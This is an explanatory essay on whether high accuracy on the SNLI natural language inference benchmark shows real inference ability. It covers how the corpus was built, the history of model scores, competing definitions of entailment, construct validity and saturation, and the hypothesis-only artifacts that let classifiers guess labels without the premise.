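# Does accuracy above 90 percent on SNLI show that a model can infer?

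## What SNLI asks and how models passed 90 percent

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding what one sentence, the premise, implies about the truth of another, the hypothesis. The answer is entailment if the hypothesis must be true when the premise is true, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. Older papers call this task recognizing textual entailment.

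The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI, contains about 570,000 pairs of English sentences, each labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced it because existing collections were too small to train neural networks on. SNLI was roughly a hundred times larger than any of them. Models have scored above 90 percent on its test set since 2018, but models of the same kinds often do much worse on other tests of inference, so it is unclear what the score shows.

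### The three labels

The Stanford NLP Group's home page for the corpus, *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, gives a few sample pairs. The premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". The premise "A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country" contradicts "The man is sleeping". The premise "An older and younger man smiling" is neutral towards "Two men are smiling and laughing at the cats playing on the floor", because the premise could be true with or without the cats.

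In a fourth sample, the premise is "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people", the hypothesis is "A man is driving down a lonely road", and the label is contradiction. Both sentences could easily be true at the same moment, but SNLI treats them as contradictory because they cannot both describe the same photograph.

Bowman and colleagues tied both sentences to one scene because whether two sentences contradict each other can depend on whether they describe the same event. Suppose one sentence reports a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other reports a boat sinking in the Atlantic. They contradict each other if they must be about the same sinking, and they are neutral if they may be about different ones. Neither assumption works well for all pairs. If sentences never have to be about the same event, hardly any contradict each other except sweeping universal claims. If they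 always do, a report that Ruth Bader Ginsburg joined the Supreme Court contradicts a report that somebody had a sandwich for lunch. Using a shared photograph mostly removes the problem, but it gives "contradiction" a somewhat special meaning.

### How Stanford collected the pairs

The premises are photo captions, nearly all from Flickr30k, an earlier collection of about 160,000 captions that crowd workers wrote for some 30,000 photographs. For SNLI, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, saw a caption but not its photo. Each worker then wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. In the instructions' example, the original caption is "Two dogs are running through a field", the true one is "There are animals outdoors", the possible one is "Some puppies are running to catch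 a stick", and the false one is "The pets are sitting on a couch".

About 2,500 people took part. They wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every premise, so the three labels are almost equally common and random guessing gets about a third of the pairs right. The hypotheses are short, averaging 8.3 words against 14.1 for the premises. Some workers saved effort by reusing the same sentence for many captions, and the Stanford team added a warning against this to its guidance. People who have to invent thousands of false captions fall into habits that leave word patterns in the hypotheses.

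The team then had other people check 56,951 pairs, about 10 percent of the total. Four workers labeled each pair, and the original writer's intended label counted as a fifth vote. After finding random guesses in an early batch, the team restricted this job to about 30 trusted workers. A pair's gold label, which counts as correct, is the one that got at least three of the five votes. All five votes matched for 58 percent of the checked pairs. About 2 percent had no label with three votes, and researchers leave those pairs out of training and testing.

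Stanford divided the corpus into 550,152 pairs for training, 10,000 for development (choosing between versions of a model) and 10,000 for testing. No Flickr30k caption appears in more than one part. Every development and test pair went through the five-vote check, but more than nine in ten training pairs did not, so their label is the one the writer was trying to satisfy. *StructBERT* (2019) reports that 549,367 training pairs, 9,842 development pairs and 9,824 test pairs have a gold label. One percentage point on the test set is therefore about 98 pairs.

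### Four kinds of model

**Word features.** The simplest successful model in the 2015 paper turns a pair of sentences into a long list of numbers and yes-or-no facts, and learns a weight for each. The list includes the sentences' difference in length, the share of words they have in common, every word and two-word sequence in the hypothesis, and every combination of a premise word with a hypothesis word of the same part of speech. After only 100 training pairs, one of the heaviest weights linked "playing" in the premise to "outside" in the hypothesis as a sign of entailment. This link comes from the Flickr photographs, most of which show outdoor scenes, rather than from the meaning of "playing". When Bowman and colleagues removed all features that name particular words, accuracy fell from 78.2 to 50.4 percent.

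A **sentence encoder** is a neural network that compresses each sentence separately into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A second network takes the two vectors and picks a label. The best of the three encoders that Bowman and colleagues tried was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a sentence word by word and updates a running memory at each step. It scored 77.6 percent. Adding up the word vectors, which discards word order, scored 75.3 percent. The small gap fits an error that Bowman and colleagues describe. The premise is about a dog biting a man in padded arm protection, the hypothesis is "A man bit a dog", and every model they tried answered entailment.

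**Attention between the sentences.** An encoder has to decide what to keep from the premise before it knows what the hypothesis will ask. Attention removes that handicap by letting the model compare the sentences word by word. Chen, Ling and colleagues (2016), in *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference*, describe a typical version, which they call ESIM. An LSTM first runs over each sentence in both directions, so that every word gets a vector that reflects its neighbours. Write aᵢ for the vector of the i-th premise word and bⱼ for that of the j-th hypothesis word. The model scores how well each two words match by multiplying their vectors:

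eᵢⱼ = aᵢ · bⱼ

It turns the scores for premise word i into weights that add up to one, and uses them to blend the hypothesis words into a single vector:

ãᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ bⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

So ãᵢ roughly represents the part of the hypothesis that corresponds to this premise word. The model then takes the difference and the product of aᵢ and ãᵢ, which Chen and colleagues expected to help expose contradictions. It does the same for every hypothesis word against the premise, runs a second LSTM over all the comparisons, and passes a summary to a classifier.

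ESIM reached 88.0 percent, or 86.5 percent without the step that matches hypothesis words to the premise. A simpler attention model that Ankur Parikh and colleagues published in 2016 reached 86.3 percent with no information about word order, which suggests that a model can score well on this test set largely by matching words.

**Fine-tuned pretrained transformers.** The first three kinds of model learn the task from SNLI's pairs, usually starting with word vectors from elsewhere. A transformer, a network with many layers of attention, is first trained at length on ordinary text. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) explains the procedure with BERT, a widely used model from 2018. In pretraining, BERT has to restore words that the training program has hidden or altered, 15 percent of the text at a time. This needs no human labels, so the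 text can run to many gigabytes. In fine-tuning, the network receives the premise and the hypothesis as one sequence with a separator between them. A small classifier sits on top, and training on SNLI's labeled pairs adjusts the whole network. Such a model does not have to learn from photo captions that a sprinter is a runner, which the 2015 models often got wrong.

### From 78.2 to 94.7 percent

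Stanford kept an informal table of published test results. These entries mark the main steps:

| Year | Model | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Classifier on word features | 78.2 |
| 2016 | ESIM combined with a TreeLSTM, an LSTM that follows each sentence's grammatical structure | 88.6 |
| 2018 | Pretrained transformer, fine-tuned on SNLI | 89.9 |
| 2018 | Ensemble (several networks combined) of a recurrent model with attention | 90.1 |
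| 2019 | SemBERT, a version of BERT with added labels for sentence roles | 91.9 |
| 2021 | EFL, a pretrained transformer with extra inference training | 93.1 |

Accuracy on SNLI rose ten points in about a year, then took another five years to rise four and a half more. The first entry above 90 percent was an ensemble from the older family of attention models, not a pretrained transformer. A single copy of that network scored 88.9 percent, so combining copies raised the score above 90.

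*Semantics-aware BERT for Language Understanding* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduces SemBERT, which combines BERT's own vectors with labels from a separate program that mark who did what to whom. In "Charlie sold a book to Sherry last week", the program labels Charlie as the seller, the book as the thing sold and Sherry as the buyer. *StructBERT* got 91.7 percent in the same year without these role labels, by changing the pretraining exercises. The two models' scores differ by about 20 test pairs, too few to show that the labels helped much.

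The 93.1 comes from EFL, a method that *Entailment as Few-Shot Learner* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2021) presents mainly for tasks other than inference. EFL recasts those tasks as inference. To judge whether a film review is positive, for example, the model decides whether the review entails a sentence such as "This is a great movie". SNLI is already an inference task, and Wang and colleagues note that for such sentence pairs their method reduces to ordinary fine-tuning. The remaining difference is that their model, RoBERTa-large (a more heavily trained relative of BERT), trained on another inference dataset, MultiNLI, before SNLI.

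*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, which has 433,000 pairs with the same three labels, but takes its premises from ten genres of written and spoken English instead of photo captions. Only five of the genres appear in the training set, so researchers can test a model on the genres it was trained on ("matched") and on the other five ("mismatched").

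It is hard to tell from the EFL paper how much training on MultiNLI first helped. Wang and colleagues report 77.6 percent for plain fine-tuning of the same RoBERTa model, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points across runs. Other papers put plain RoBERTa at about 91 percent, so some of those runs probably failed to train, and the real gain is likely closer to two points than fifteen. It is also unclear whether the 93.1 percent score comes from SNLI's test set or its development set. Stanford lists it as a test score, but the paper describes its results as coming from development sets, and its count of 9,842 SNLI pairs matches the development set, not the test set.

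EFL may not have been the first model to pass 93 percent either. Liu and colleagues reported SNLI scores of 93.4 and 93.6 percent in April 2020, but the result is missing from Stanford's table. Their training method slightly alters the word vectors and penalizes the model when its answer changes.

The highest published accuracy is 94.7 percent, by a model named UnitedSynT5. In *First Train to Generate, then Generate to Train*, Banerjee, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) thought SNLI had too little variety to push scores further, so they used a language model, FLAN-T5 XL, to write more of it. They set aside 5 percent of the training pairs as examples. For each of the remaining pairs, about 521,900, they gave the model the premise, a target label and two of the example pairs, and asked for a new hypothesis. For a premise about a young blond boy eating a banana, with contradiction as the target,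 it produced "A young boy is eating a kiwi."

A filter then removed 54,216 of the new pairs, either because they duplicated existing pairs or because a strong SNLI classifier disagreed with the intended label. The remaining 467,683 were added to the human-written pairs as training data. Trained on the combined set, a classifier with 335 million parameters (adjustable weights) reached 93.5 percent accuracy, and one with 3 billion reached 94.7 percent.

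Banerjee and colleagues describe the new data as more diverse, and its wording may be, but the premises are still SNLI's own captions and the generator worked from SNLI examples. The filter removes the generator's mistakes, but it also removes correct pairs that the existing classifier would get wrong, and a new model would have learned the most from those. The method gives a model nearly twice as much training on SNLI's kind of question.

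*Don't Learn, Ground* (Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues, November 2025) still gave 94.7 percent as the best result on SNLI, and no higher one seems to have appeared by December 2026.

### Lower scores on other tests

The problem appeared early, when Bowman and colleagues tested their LSTM on SICK, a smaller set of sentence pairs that also uses three labels. The model scored 77.6 percent on SNLI but only 46.7 percent on SICK. It labeled more of SICK's neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral, and Bowman and colleagues suspected that this was because the two projects had explained the labels to people slightly differently. Training on SNLI still helped, since after further training on SICK the model reached 80.8 percent, compared with 71.3 percent for a model trained on SICK alone.

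Researchers picked out a "hard" subset of SNLI's test set, containing the pairs that one classifier got wrong when it saw only the hypothesis. DIIN, an attention model from 2017, scores 88.0 percent on the full test set, according to Stanford's table, but 72.7 percent on the hard subset, according to *Adversarial NLI* (2019). A difference in instructions cannot explain this drop, because the captions, writers and labeling rules are the same.

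Pretraining did not solve the problem. In *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) trained models on one inference dataset and tested them on another. The datasets included SNLI and MultiNLI, whose writers had very similar instructions. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) cites their work as evidence that BERT's accuracy drops markedly on inferences unlike those in its training set. Ignatev and colleagues also write that fine-tuned inference models often do poorly on new data. A model can thus score 90 percent on SNLI and lose much of that accuracy on questions written by other people, or on SNLI's own questions once the easy ones are removed.

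## What would count as inference ability, and what a score can show

If a model scores 90 percent on SNLI and 70 percent on another test, the drop counts against its ability to infer only if both tests measure inference. Researchers have never agreed on what a test must do to measure inference. They also mean different things when they say that a score "reflects" inference, and evidence that a score reflects inference in one sense may be irrelevant to whether it does in another.

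### Strict entailment and the typical reader

In logic and formal linguistics, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible world in which the premise is true. "Three dogs are on the sidewalk" entails "More than one dog is on the sidewalk", because every world with three dogs on the sidewalk has more than one there.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), point out that this definition assumes fixed meanings that someone could write down in advance and apply in every context. That is hard to do for a natural language, and researchers have rarely if ever tested language systems directly against the definition. The definition also has odd consequences. Korman, Mack and colleagues, in *Defining Textual Entailment* (2018), note that a self-contradictory sentence strictly entails every other sentence, because it isn't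 true in any world. Mathematical axioms entail all their theorems, including those nobody has proved yet, but a search engine that answered a question about a difficult theorem by listing the axioms would not be useful.

Ido Dagan and colleagues defined entailment by a reader's judgment instead of by possible worlds when they set up the Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges, a series of competitions that began in 2005. Under their definition, a premise entails a hypothesis if a person reading the premise would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true, given an ordinary command of language and common background knowledge. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) quotes the annotation guidelines for the first challenge, which accepted inferences that were "very probable (but not completely certain)". This looser standard suited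 the competition because its sentence pairs came from seven practical tasks, such as question answering and machine translation.

Korman and colleagues agree that the definition should mention readers, but they find counterexamples to Dagan's wording. Anybody who reads "Lions are dangerous" could infer that they are reading something, but the claim about lions does not entail that. The inference has to start from what the premise states. "Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath" surely entails that Charles has no morbid fear of bathing, yet hardly any reader would think of this. Korman and colleagues therefore ask what a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring, whether or not the reader actually infers it. They add that the answer can vary with the group of readers. New Zealanders, unlike most other people, can infer from "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" that Rudd is from New Zealand.

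Korman and colleagues' definition requires a conclusion to be justified, but SNLI's labels are set by majority vote, which records only what people concluded. By that definition, all five voters could be wrong about a pair, and a model would still be marked correct for giving their answer.

### Can anyone make the notion precise?

Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch objected in 2005 that Dagan's test was too vague. According to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, the three wanted to limit how much world knowledge an inference may use and to separate entailment from implicature, which is what a sentence suggests beyond what it commits the speaker to. "Most of the passengers survived" suggests that some died, because a writer who knew that everyone survived would have said so. Other implicatures come with a particular word, such as "but", which suggests a contrast. If a dataset uses one label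 for all of these, readers cannot tell from the overall score which of them a system handles.

Christopher Manning replied in 2006 that researchers should not prescribe which inferences are allowed. He argued that the task should feel natural to untrained annotators, and that systems should model the inferences people make in practice, including implicatures. The abstract of his talk *Robust Textual Inference* (Manning, 2006) describes the goal as drawing conclusions from any piece of text "as a human would", using whatever common sense that requires.

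Both sides preferred "inference" to "entailment" because the task had moved so far from logical entailment. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski find no formal agreement since then, but they see a clear drift towards Manning's position and cite SNLI, which Manning co-authored, as an example.

Manning's position is easy to defend if the goal is to build a useful system, but it makes scores harder to interpret. If the standard is whatever untrained people say, a score of 92 percent reflects a mix of logic, vocabulary, world knowledge and guesses about what a writer probably meant, in unknown proportions.

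SNLI's instructions tell workers to rely on the caption and what they know about the world, which is Manning's approach, but a true caption must be "definitely" true, which is stricter than Dagan's "most likely". The table applies each standard to four pairs, three from Korman and colleagues and one from Bowman and colleagues. None of them is an SNLI item, so the last column is an interpretation of SNLI's instructions.

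| Premise | Hypothesis | Strict logic | Dagan's test | SNLI's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are Algerians in Paris | There are Algerians in France | Not entailed | Entailed | Entailment |
| Most of the passengers survived the crash | Some of the passengers died | Not entailed | Entailed | Unclear |
| John entered a million-ticket raffle | John lost the raffle | Not entailed | Entailed | Neutral |
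| A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean | A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean | Not entailed | Not entailed | Contradiction |

The Algerian pair is not a strict logical entailment, because Paris could have been in another country. Korman and colleagues dropped "most likely" from their own definition because of the raffle pair, in which John almost certainly lost but the premise leaves open who won.

### One boat or two

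Logical notation shows where the assumption about a shared event enters the boat example. The premise and the hypothesis are:

∃x (boat(x) ∧ sank-in-Pacific(x))

∃y (boat(y) ∧ sank-in-Atlantic(y))

The formulas don't require x and y to be the same boat, so both sentences can be true if two boats sank. If we add that x = y and that the boat sank only once, the sentences contradict each other.

The same kind of assumption can produce an entailment. Bowman and colleagues pair "A tourist visited New York" with "A tourist visited the city". The first entails the second if "the city" is New York, and the pair is neutral if it could be some other city.

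Treating both SNLI captions as descriptions of the same photo does not settle every case, as Bowman and colleagues admit in a footnote. A worker given a caption about a dog lying in the grass can safely assume that this dog is the most prominent thing in the photo, and probably the only dog, and can write a false caption about it. But "A dog is running" is false of the photo only if no second dog is running in it.

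Contradictions make up about a third of SNLI, and nearly all of them depend on the convention that both sentences describe the same photograph. A perfect logician who did not know this convention would label most of them neutral and could not score much above 67 percent, which is lower than the 78.2 percent scored by the word-feature classifier of 2015.

A model can learn the convention from half a million training examples, and there is nothing wrong with that. But the convention gives wrong answers when two sentences come from news reports about different events. Models may therefore lose some accuracy on other tests because they apply SNLI's rules where they do not hold.

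### What "the score reflects inference" can mean

The phrase covers at least three claims:

1. Accuracy: the model gets items of SNLI's kind right, including ones it has never seen.
2. Transfer: the model would also get inference items of other kinds right.
3. Method: the model reaches its answers by working out how the hypothesis relates to the premise.

For the accuracy claim, the test score is itself good evidence, and the main uncertainty is which pairs happened to land in the test set. If a model gets a proportion p of n independent items right, the standard error of its score is

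SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.92 × 0.08 / 9,824) ≈ 0.0027

for a score of 92 percent on SNLI's 9,824 labeled test pairs. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is about 0.5 percentage points. So the model's accuracy on pairs of this kind is probably between 91.5 and 92.5 percent.

The items are not quite independent, because workers wrote three hypotheses for each caption and the test pairs come from only about 3,300 captions. If a model's errors on pairs with the same caption had a correlation of 0.1, the variance would be 1.2 times as large and the margin of error would grow to about 0.6 points, which is still small. A more serious limit is that Stanford split the corpus by caption but not by writer, so one person's habits can appear in both training and test pairs. New pairs written by different people under the same instructions would be a stronger test. Accuracy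 also means agreement with the gold label, so mislabeled pairs limit the score a model can reach by inferring correctly.

To test the transfer claim, the model should be evaluated on other datasets without further training, since training on them would let it learn patterns specific to them. A good result would support the claim, but a bad one would be harder to interpret because the other dataset's labels may be defined differently, as SICK's seem to be. The clearest evidence against transfer would come from a test that keeps SNLI's labeling rules and changes only the kind of inference.

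Accuracy alone cannot show that a model reaches its answers by inference, because the model could reach the same answers another way. To test how it reaches them, a researcher has to change the input. One test is to hide the premise and measure how much accuracy drops. Another is to replace one word of the premise so that the right label changes, and check whether the model's answer changes too.

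Some official definitions of the task include a condition on how the answer is reached. The *RTE5 Pilot Guidelines* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology allow background knowledge to help a premise entail a hypothesis, but that knowledge alone must not be enough. Poliak gives an example from the third RTE challenge in which the premise is that Boris Becker is a former professional tennis player for Germany, and the hypothesis is that he is a Wimbledon champion. The hypothesis is true, and many readers know it, but the label is "not entailed" because the premise does not support it. By this standard, a model that labels an SNLI pair correctly from the hypothesis alone has not recognized an entailment.

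A model can use both sentences without inferring. One that counts shared words, for example, will label "A dog bit a man" as entailing "A man bit a dog". The claim that a model reaches its answers by inference is therefore a matter of degree, and researchers have to check it for one kind of relation at a time.

These claims can be true or false in most combinations. A model that uses a good shortcut can be accurate on SNLI but fail to transfer. A model can relate two sentences properly and still fail on a legal text because it lacks the vocabulary. Less obviously, a model can transfer without using the right method when the second dataset has the same flaws as the first. This is a real possibility for SNLI and MultiNLI because their writers followed very similar instructions.

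### Construct validity

Psychologists have long tried to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as reasoning or personality traits, which they call constructs. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to benchmarks for language models. They distinguish several kinds of evidence for construct validity, four of which are useful for SNLI.

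A test has content validity if it covers all the important aspects of the construct. FraCaS, a set of about 350 items that linguists wrote by hand in the 1990s, illustrates what covering inference might involve. Poliak lists its nine categories, which include quantifiers, comparatives, ellipsis, references to time and attitudes such as belief. SNLI's premises are captions describing what somebody could see in a photograph, so they seldom concern what a person used to believe or the order of two events.

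The Stanford researchers took SNLI's premises from an existing collection because its literal descriptions suited their plan, not because they represented inference in general. Bean and colleagues call it convenience sampling when researchers take test items from readily available datasets. About 12 percent of the benchmarks they reviewed relied on it entirely, and another 27 percent in part. The term only partly applies to SNLI, because its hypotheses were new. Although the corpus is a decent sample of inferences about everyday visible scenes, it represents inference as a whole poorly.

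A test has convergent validity if its scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same construct. This is easy to confuse with the transfer claim. Suppose three models score 88, 90 and 92 percent on SNLI, and 60, 65 and 70 percent on another inference test. Each model loses more than 20 points, which counts against the transfer claim. But both tests rank the models in the same order, so someone who chose the model with the highest SNLI score would also get the best one on the other test. Estimating convergent validity requires scores from many models, because a large drop for one model doesn't show whether the two sets of scores correlate.

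Discriminant validity requires that scores not correlate strongly with measures of other things. This is hard to show for language models, because larger ones tend to do better at almost everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted statistical models to results from a public leaderboard. The standard psychological method, which estimates hidden abilities from the scores, produced estimates that largely reflected the size of each network. On SNLI, the larger UnitedSynT5 classifier beat the smaller one by 1.2 points, but a network nine times as large probably does better on many other language tests too, so the gain is weak evidence of better inference in particular. The most damaging correlation for SNLI would be with skill at guessing labels from the hypothesis alone.

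Criterion validity is usually judged against an outcome outside the test that people care about. For SNLI, this could be how well a model spots statements in a summary that the original document does not support. The early RTE challenges were closer to such outcomes because they took their pairs from practical tasks. Poliak notes that academic labs often cannot run evaluations inside real applications, and that many common stand-alone tests might not predict their results. EFL, a method that recasts other tasks as inference, suggests that training on inference data helps with those tasks, but it does not show that a model with a higher SNLI score will be more useful.

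Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should work out which correlations to expect before they build a test. A nomological network, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955, is a map of how a construct relates to other constructs and to observable results. In one well-supported theory of human abilities, for example, reasoning is a broad capability that covers narrow tasks such as syllogisms and continuing a number sequence, and has expected links to working memory and processing speed. Labeling caption pairs is likewise one of many narrow tasks within the capability of inference from text, so a high score on it does not establish that a model has the capability.

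Freiesleben defends this account against two others. On Denny Borsboom's causal account, a test is valid only if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this requirement is too strict for language models, since it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask instead whether the conclusions people draw from a score are warranted. Freiesleben objects that this approach offers little help in working out what the construct is. The long argument over the meaning of "entailment" suggests that the objection is fair for SNLI.

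But networks of correlations have a serious weakness for SNLI. If models learn the same shortcut from several datasets with similar instructions, their scores on those datasets will correlate, as a network would predict, even though none of the scores measures inference. Borsboom's condition would exclude this case. Researchers can use the part of it they need, without claiming that a model has an inner attribute called inference, by changing the premise and checking whether the answer changes as it should. These experiments bear on the method claim, while correlations bear mainly on the transfer claim.

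### When scores crowd together near the top

Two position papers from 2021 raised different concerns about high benchmark scores. Samuel Bowman, SNLI's first author, and George Dahl argued that evaluation of language understanding was broken because unreliable systems already scored so high that better ones had little room to show an improvement. They called for larger, better-designed test sets with more reliable labels, and doubted that adversarial collection would fix the underlying faults. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues objected to treating a few influential datasets as measures of general ability. If they are right, a harder version of SNLI would not help much, because people would still treat it as such a measure.

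Bean and colleagues used Raji's definition of a benchmark, as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon, and checked how well researchers connect the three. Their 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from conference papers published from 2018 to 2024, a sample that does not include SNLI. About 78 percent of the papers defined the phenomenon they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 percent gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

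Sampling error matters most when scores are close. If two models both scored around 92 percent on separate samples the size of SNLI's test set, their scores would need to differ by about 0.8 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Since models are normally tested on the same pairs, a more precise method is to count only the pairs that exactly one of the two gets right. If there were 400 such pairs, the number of correct answers from two equally good models would differ by no more than about 39, or 0.4 points, in 95 percent of cases.

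Saturation is the state in which a benchmark hardly separates the best models any more. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measure it by comparing the gap between the best and the fifth-best score with the standard error of that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE(s₁ − s₅)

S = exp(−R²)

S is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to the noise, and close to 0 when it is large. Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 scored 0.7 or higher, which Akhtar and colleagues call high or very high saturation. Benchmarks with more test items were less saturated. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, although the age trend on its own was not statistically significant. Private test sets made no clear difference, but only four of the benchmarks had them.

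Five of the highest published SNLI scores are 94.7, 93.6, 93.5, 93.4 and 93.1 percent. With these scores, the formula gives S ≈ 0.80, which is high saturation. However, this result depends on how Akhtar and colleagues compute the standard error. They replace the number of items with its square root, an unusual choice meant to stop huge test sets from dominating the comparison, so SNLI's 9,824 pairs count as about 99. With the real number, S is practically zero and SNLI falls into the least saturated category. When they tested this choice on their own benchmarks, the ranking changed little, but only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category.

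For a single test such as SNLI, the actual number of items is the better guide to the margin of error. The best model leads the fifth by 1.6 points, more than twice the margin of error of about 0.7 points for such a gap, so it does stand out. The other four are within half a point of each other, too close to rank on overall accuracy alone.

Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation is not bad in itself. If a benchmark is valid, a cluster of scores near the ceiling may mean that models have mastered the task. But they take the highest score so far as the ceiling, so their index cannot distinguish mastery from a limit that all the models share for some other reason. Scores would also bunch around 93 percent if every model had found the same shortcuts, or if most of the remaining errors came from wrong labels. Although scores have saturated among models trained on SNLI, the test still separates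 language models that have had no such training.

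## Tests that hide the premise

Judging whether "A man is sleeping" is true of a photograph requires some knowledge of the photograph, and in SNLI only the premise provides it. If a classifier can label hypotheses without seeing their premises, the hypotheses must contain clues to their labels. In 2018, three research groups independently trained such classifiers, and all three beat chance by a wide margin.

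### Labeling the hypothesis alone

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, a simple text classifier that ignores word order except in pairs of neighbouring words, on SNLI's hypotheses and labels without the premises. It labeled 67.0 percent of the test hypotheses correctly, compared with 34.3 percent for always choosing the most common label, entailment. Two other hypothesis-only models, one of them an attention model with its premise removed, gave similar results. On MultiNLI, fastText scored 53.9 percent on the matched genres and 52.3 percent on the mismatched ones, compared with about 35 percent for always choosing the most common label.

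*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports 69.0 percent accuracy on SNLI for InferSent, an LSTM sentence encoder, given only the hypothesis. The model also beat always guessing the most common label on five of the nine other datasets tested. Its largest relative gains over that baseline were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets in which people wrote hypotheses to fit a given label.

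A high hypothesis-only score can come from general knowledge as well as from the writers' habits. On a dataset that a program had built from older annotations, Poliak and colleagues' model reached 86.6 percent, while the best published result was 80.6 percent. Many of the hypotheses were sentences like "Experts were sentient", which are true of experts in general. A model that labels these correctly may have learned something about the world, but it has not inferred anything from the premise. SNLI's hypothesis-only score is harder to defend this way, because general knowledge can't settle whether a particular man is sleeping.

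Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, used Naive Bayes, which picks the label that makes the hypothesis's words most probable, treating each word as independent. This crude method got 63.3 percent on SNLI but 56.7 percent on SICK, the smaller set of sentence pairs on which the 2015 LSTM did badly. The SICK score is exactly what a model would get by always answering "neutral". The datasets are comparable because both started from Flickr captions and have similar vocabularies. The main difference is that SICK's makers derived its sentences with hand-written rules, while SNLI's workers made up a sentence for each label. Tsuchiya suspected that this difference was the source of the clues.

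### The words that give labels away

To find the clues, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label, which they call a class:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) × p(class)) ]

The numerator is how often the word and the class occur together, and the denominator is how often they would if they were unrelated. PMI is zero if they are unrelated and positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance.

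The word counts in Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, make a convenient example. In their sample of 133,629 SNLI training pairs, "sleeping" occurs 1,747 times, and 84 percent of those are in contradictions. About a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, so with natural logarithms

PMI(sleeping, contradiction) = log(0.84 ÷ 1/3) = log 2.52 ≈ 0.92

"Vacation" occurs only 141 times, but 94 percent of those are in neutral hypotheses, so its PMI with neutral is higher, about 1.04. Ranking by plain PMI would therefore put many rare words near the top, though they help a classifier very little. Gururangan and colleagues countered this by adding 100 to the raw counts. With 100 extra occurrences of each word in each class, "sleeping" falls slightly to 0.83 and "vacation" drops to 0.46.

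The words they found suggest a few habits:

| Label | Typical words | Probable habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, at least | Replacing a specific word or number with a vaguer one |
| Neutral | tall, sad, first, favorite, because | Adding a plausible detail or a reason |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, sleeping, cat | Denying the scene or putting something incompatible in it |

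A worker in a hurry can use "sleeping" to contradict almost any activity, and "cat" is probably common in contradictions because so many of the photos show dogs. One premise in SNLI describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that there are "at least three people" there, the neutral one is that she is selling sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradiction is that she is not taking money for any of the sticks.

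Phrases can be stronger clues than single words. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) found in *HypoNLI* that 96.4 percent of training hypotheses containing "in this picture" were entailments. A classifier that used only such patterns of up to three words scored 64.4 percent on the test set.

The length of the hypothesis also helps predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis has 9 words, while 60 percent of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailed. This makes sense if workers often lengthened a caption to write a neutral hypothesis and shortened it to write an entailed one.

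No single clue helps a classifier much. None of the five words most closely tied to contradiction appears in more than 3.2 percent of contradictions. FastText reached 67 percent accuracy by combining many weak clues. Because each clue is weak, someone reading SNLI pairs one at a time would be unlikely to notice the problem.

Some of the habits probably came from Stanford's instructions. In the instructions' example about two dogs in a field, the true caption uses "animals" and "outdoors", two typical entailment words, and drops the number of dogs. The possible caption adds a purpose, and the false one mentions a couch. In Proebsting and Poliak's sample, 81 percent of the uses of "couch" are in contradictions.

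### Easy and Hard items

Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test set in two. The Easy subset contains the pairs that fastText labeled correctly without the premise, and the Hard subset contains the rest, about 3,240 pairs. They trained three attention models on the ordinary SNLI training set, with premises, and scored them on both subsets. One of the three, DAM, is the simple word-matching model that Ankur Parikh and colleagues published in 2016.

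| Model | Full test set (%) | Easy (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 |

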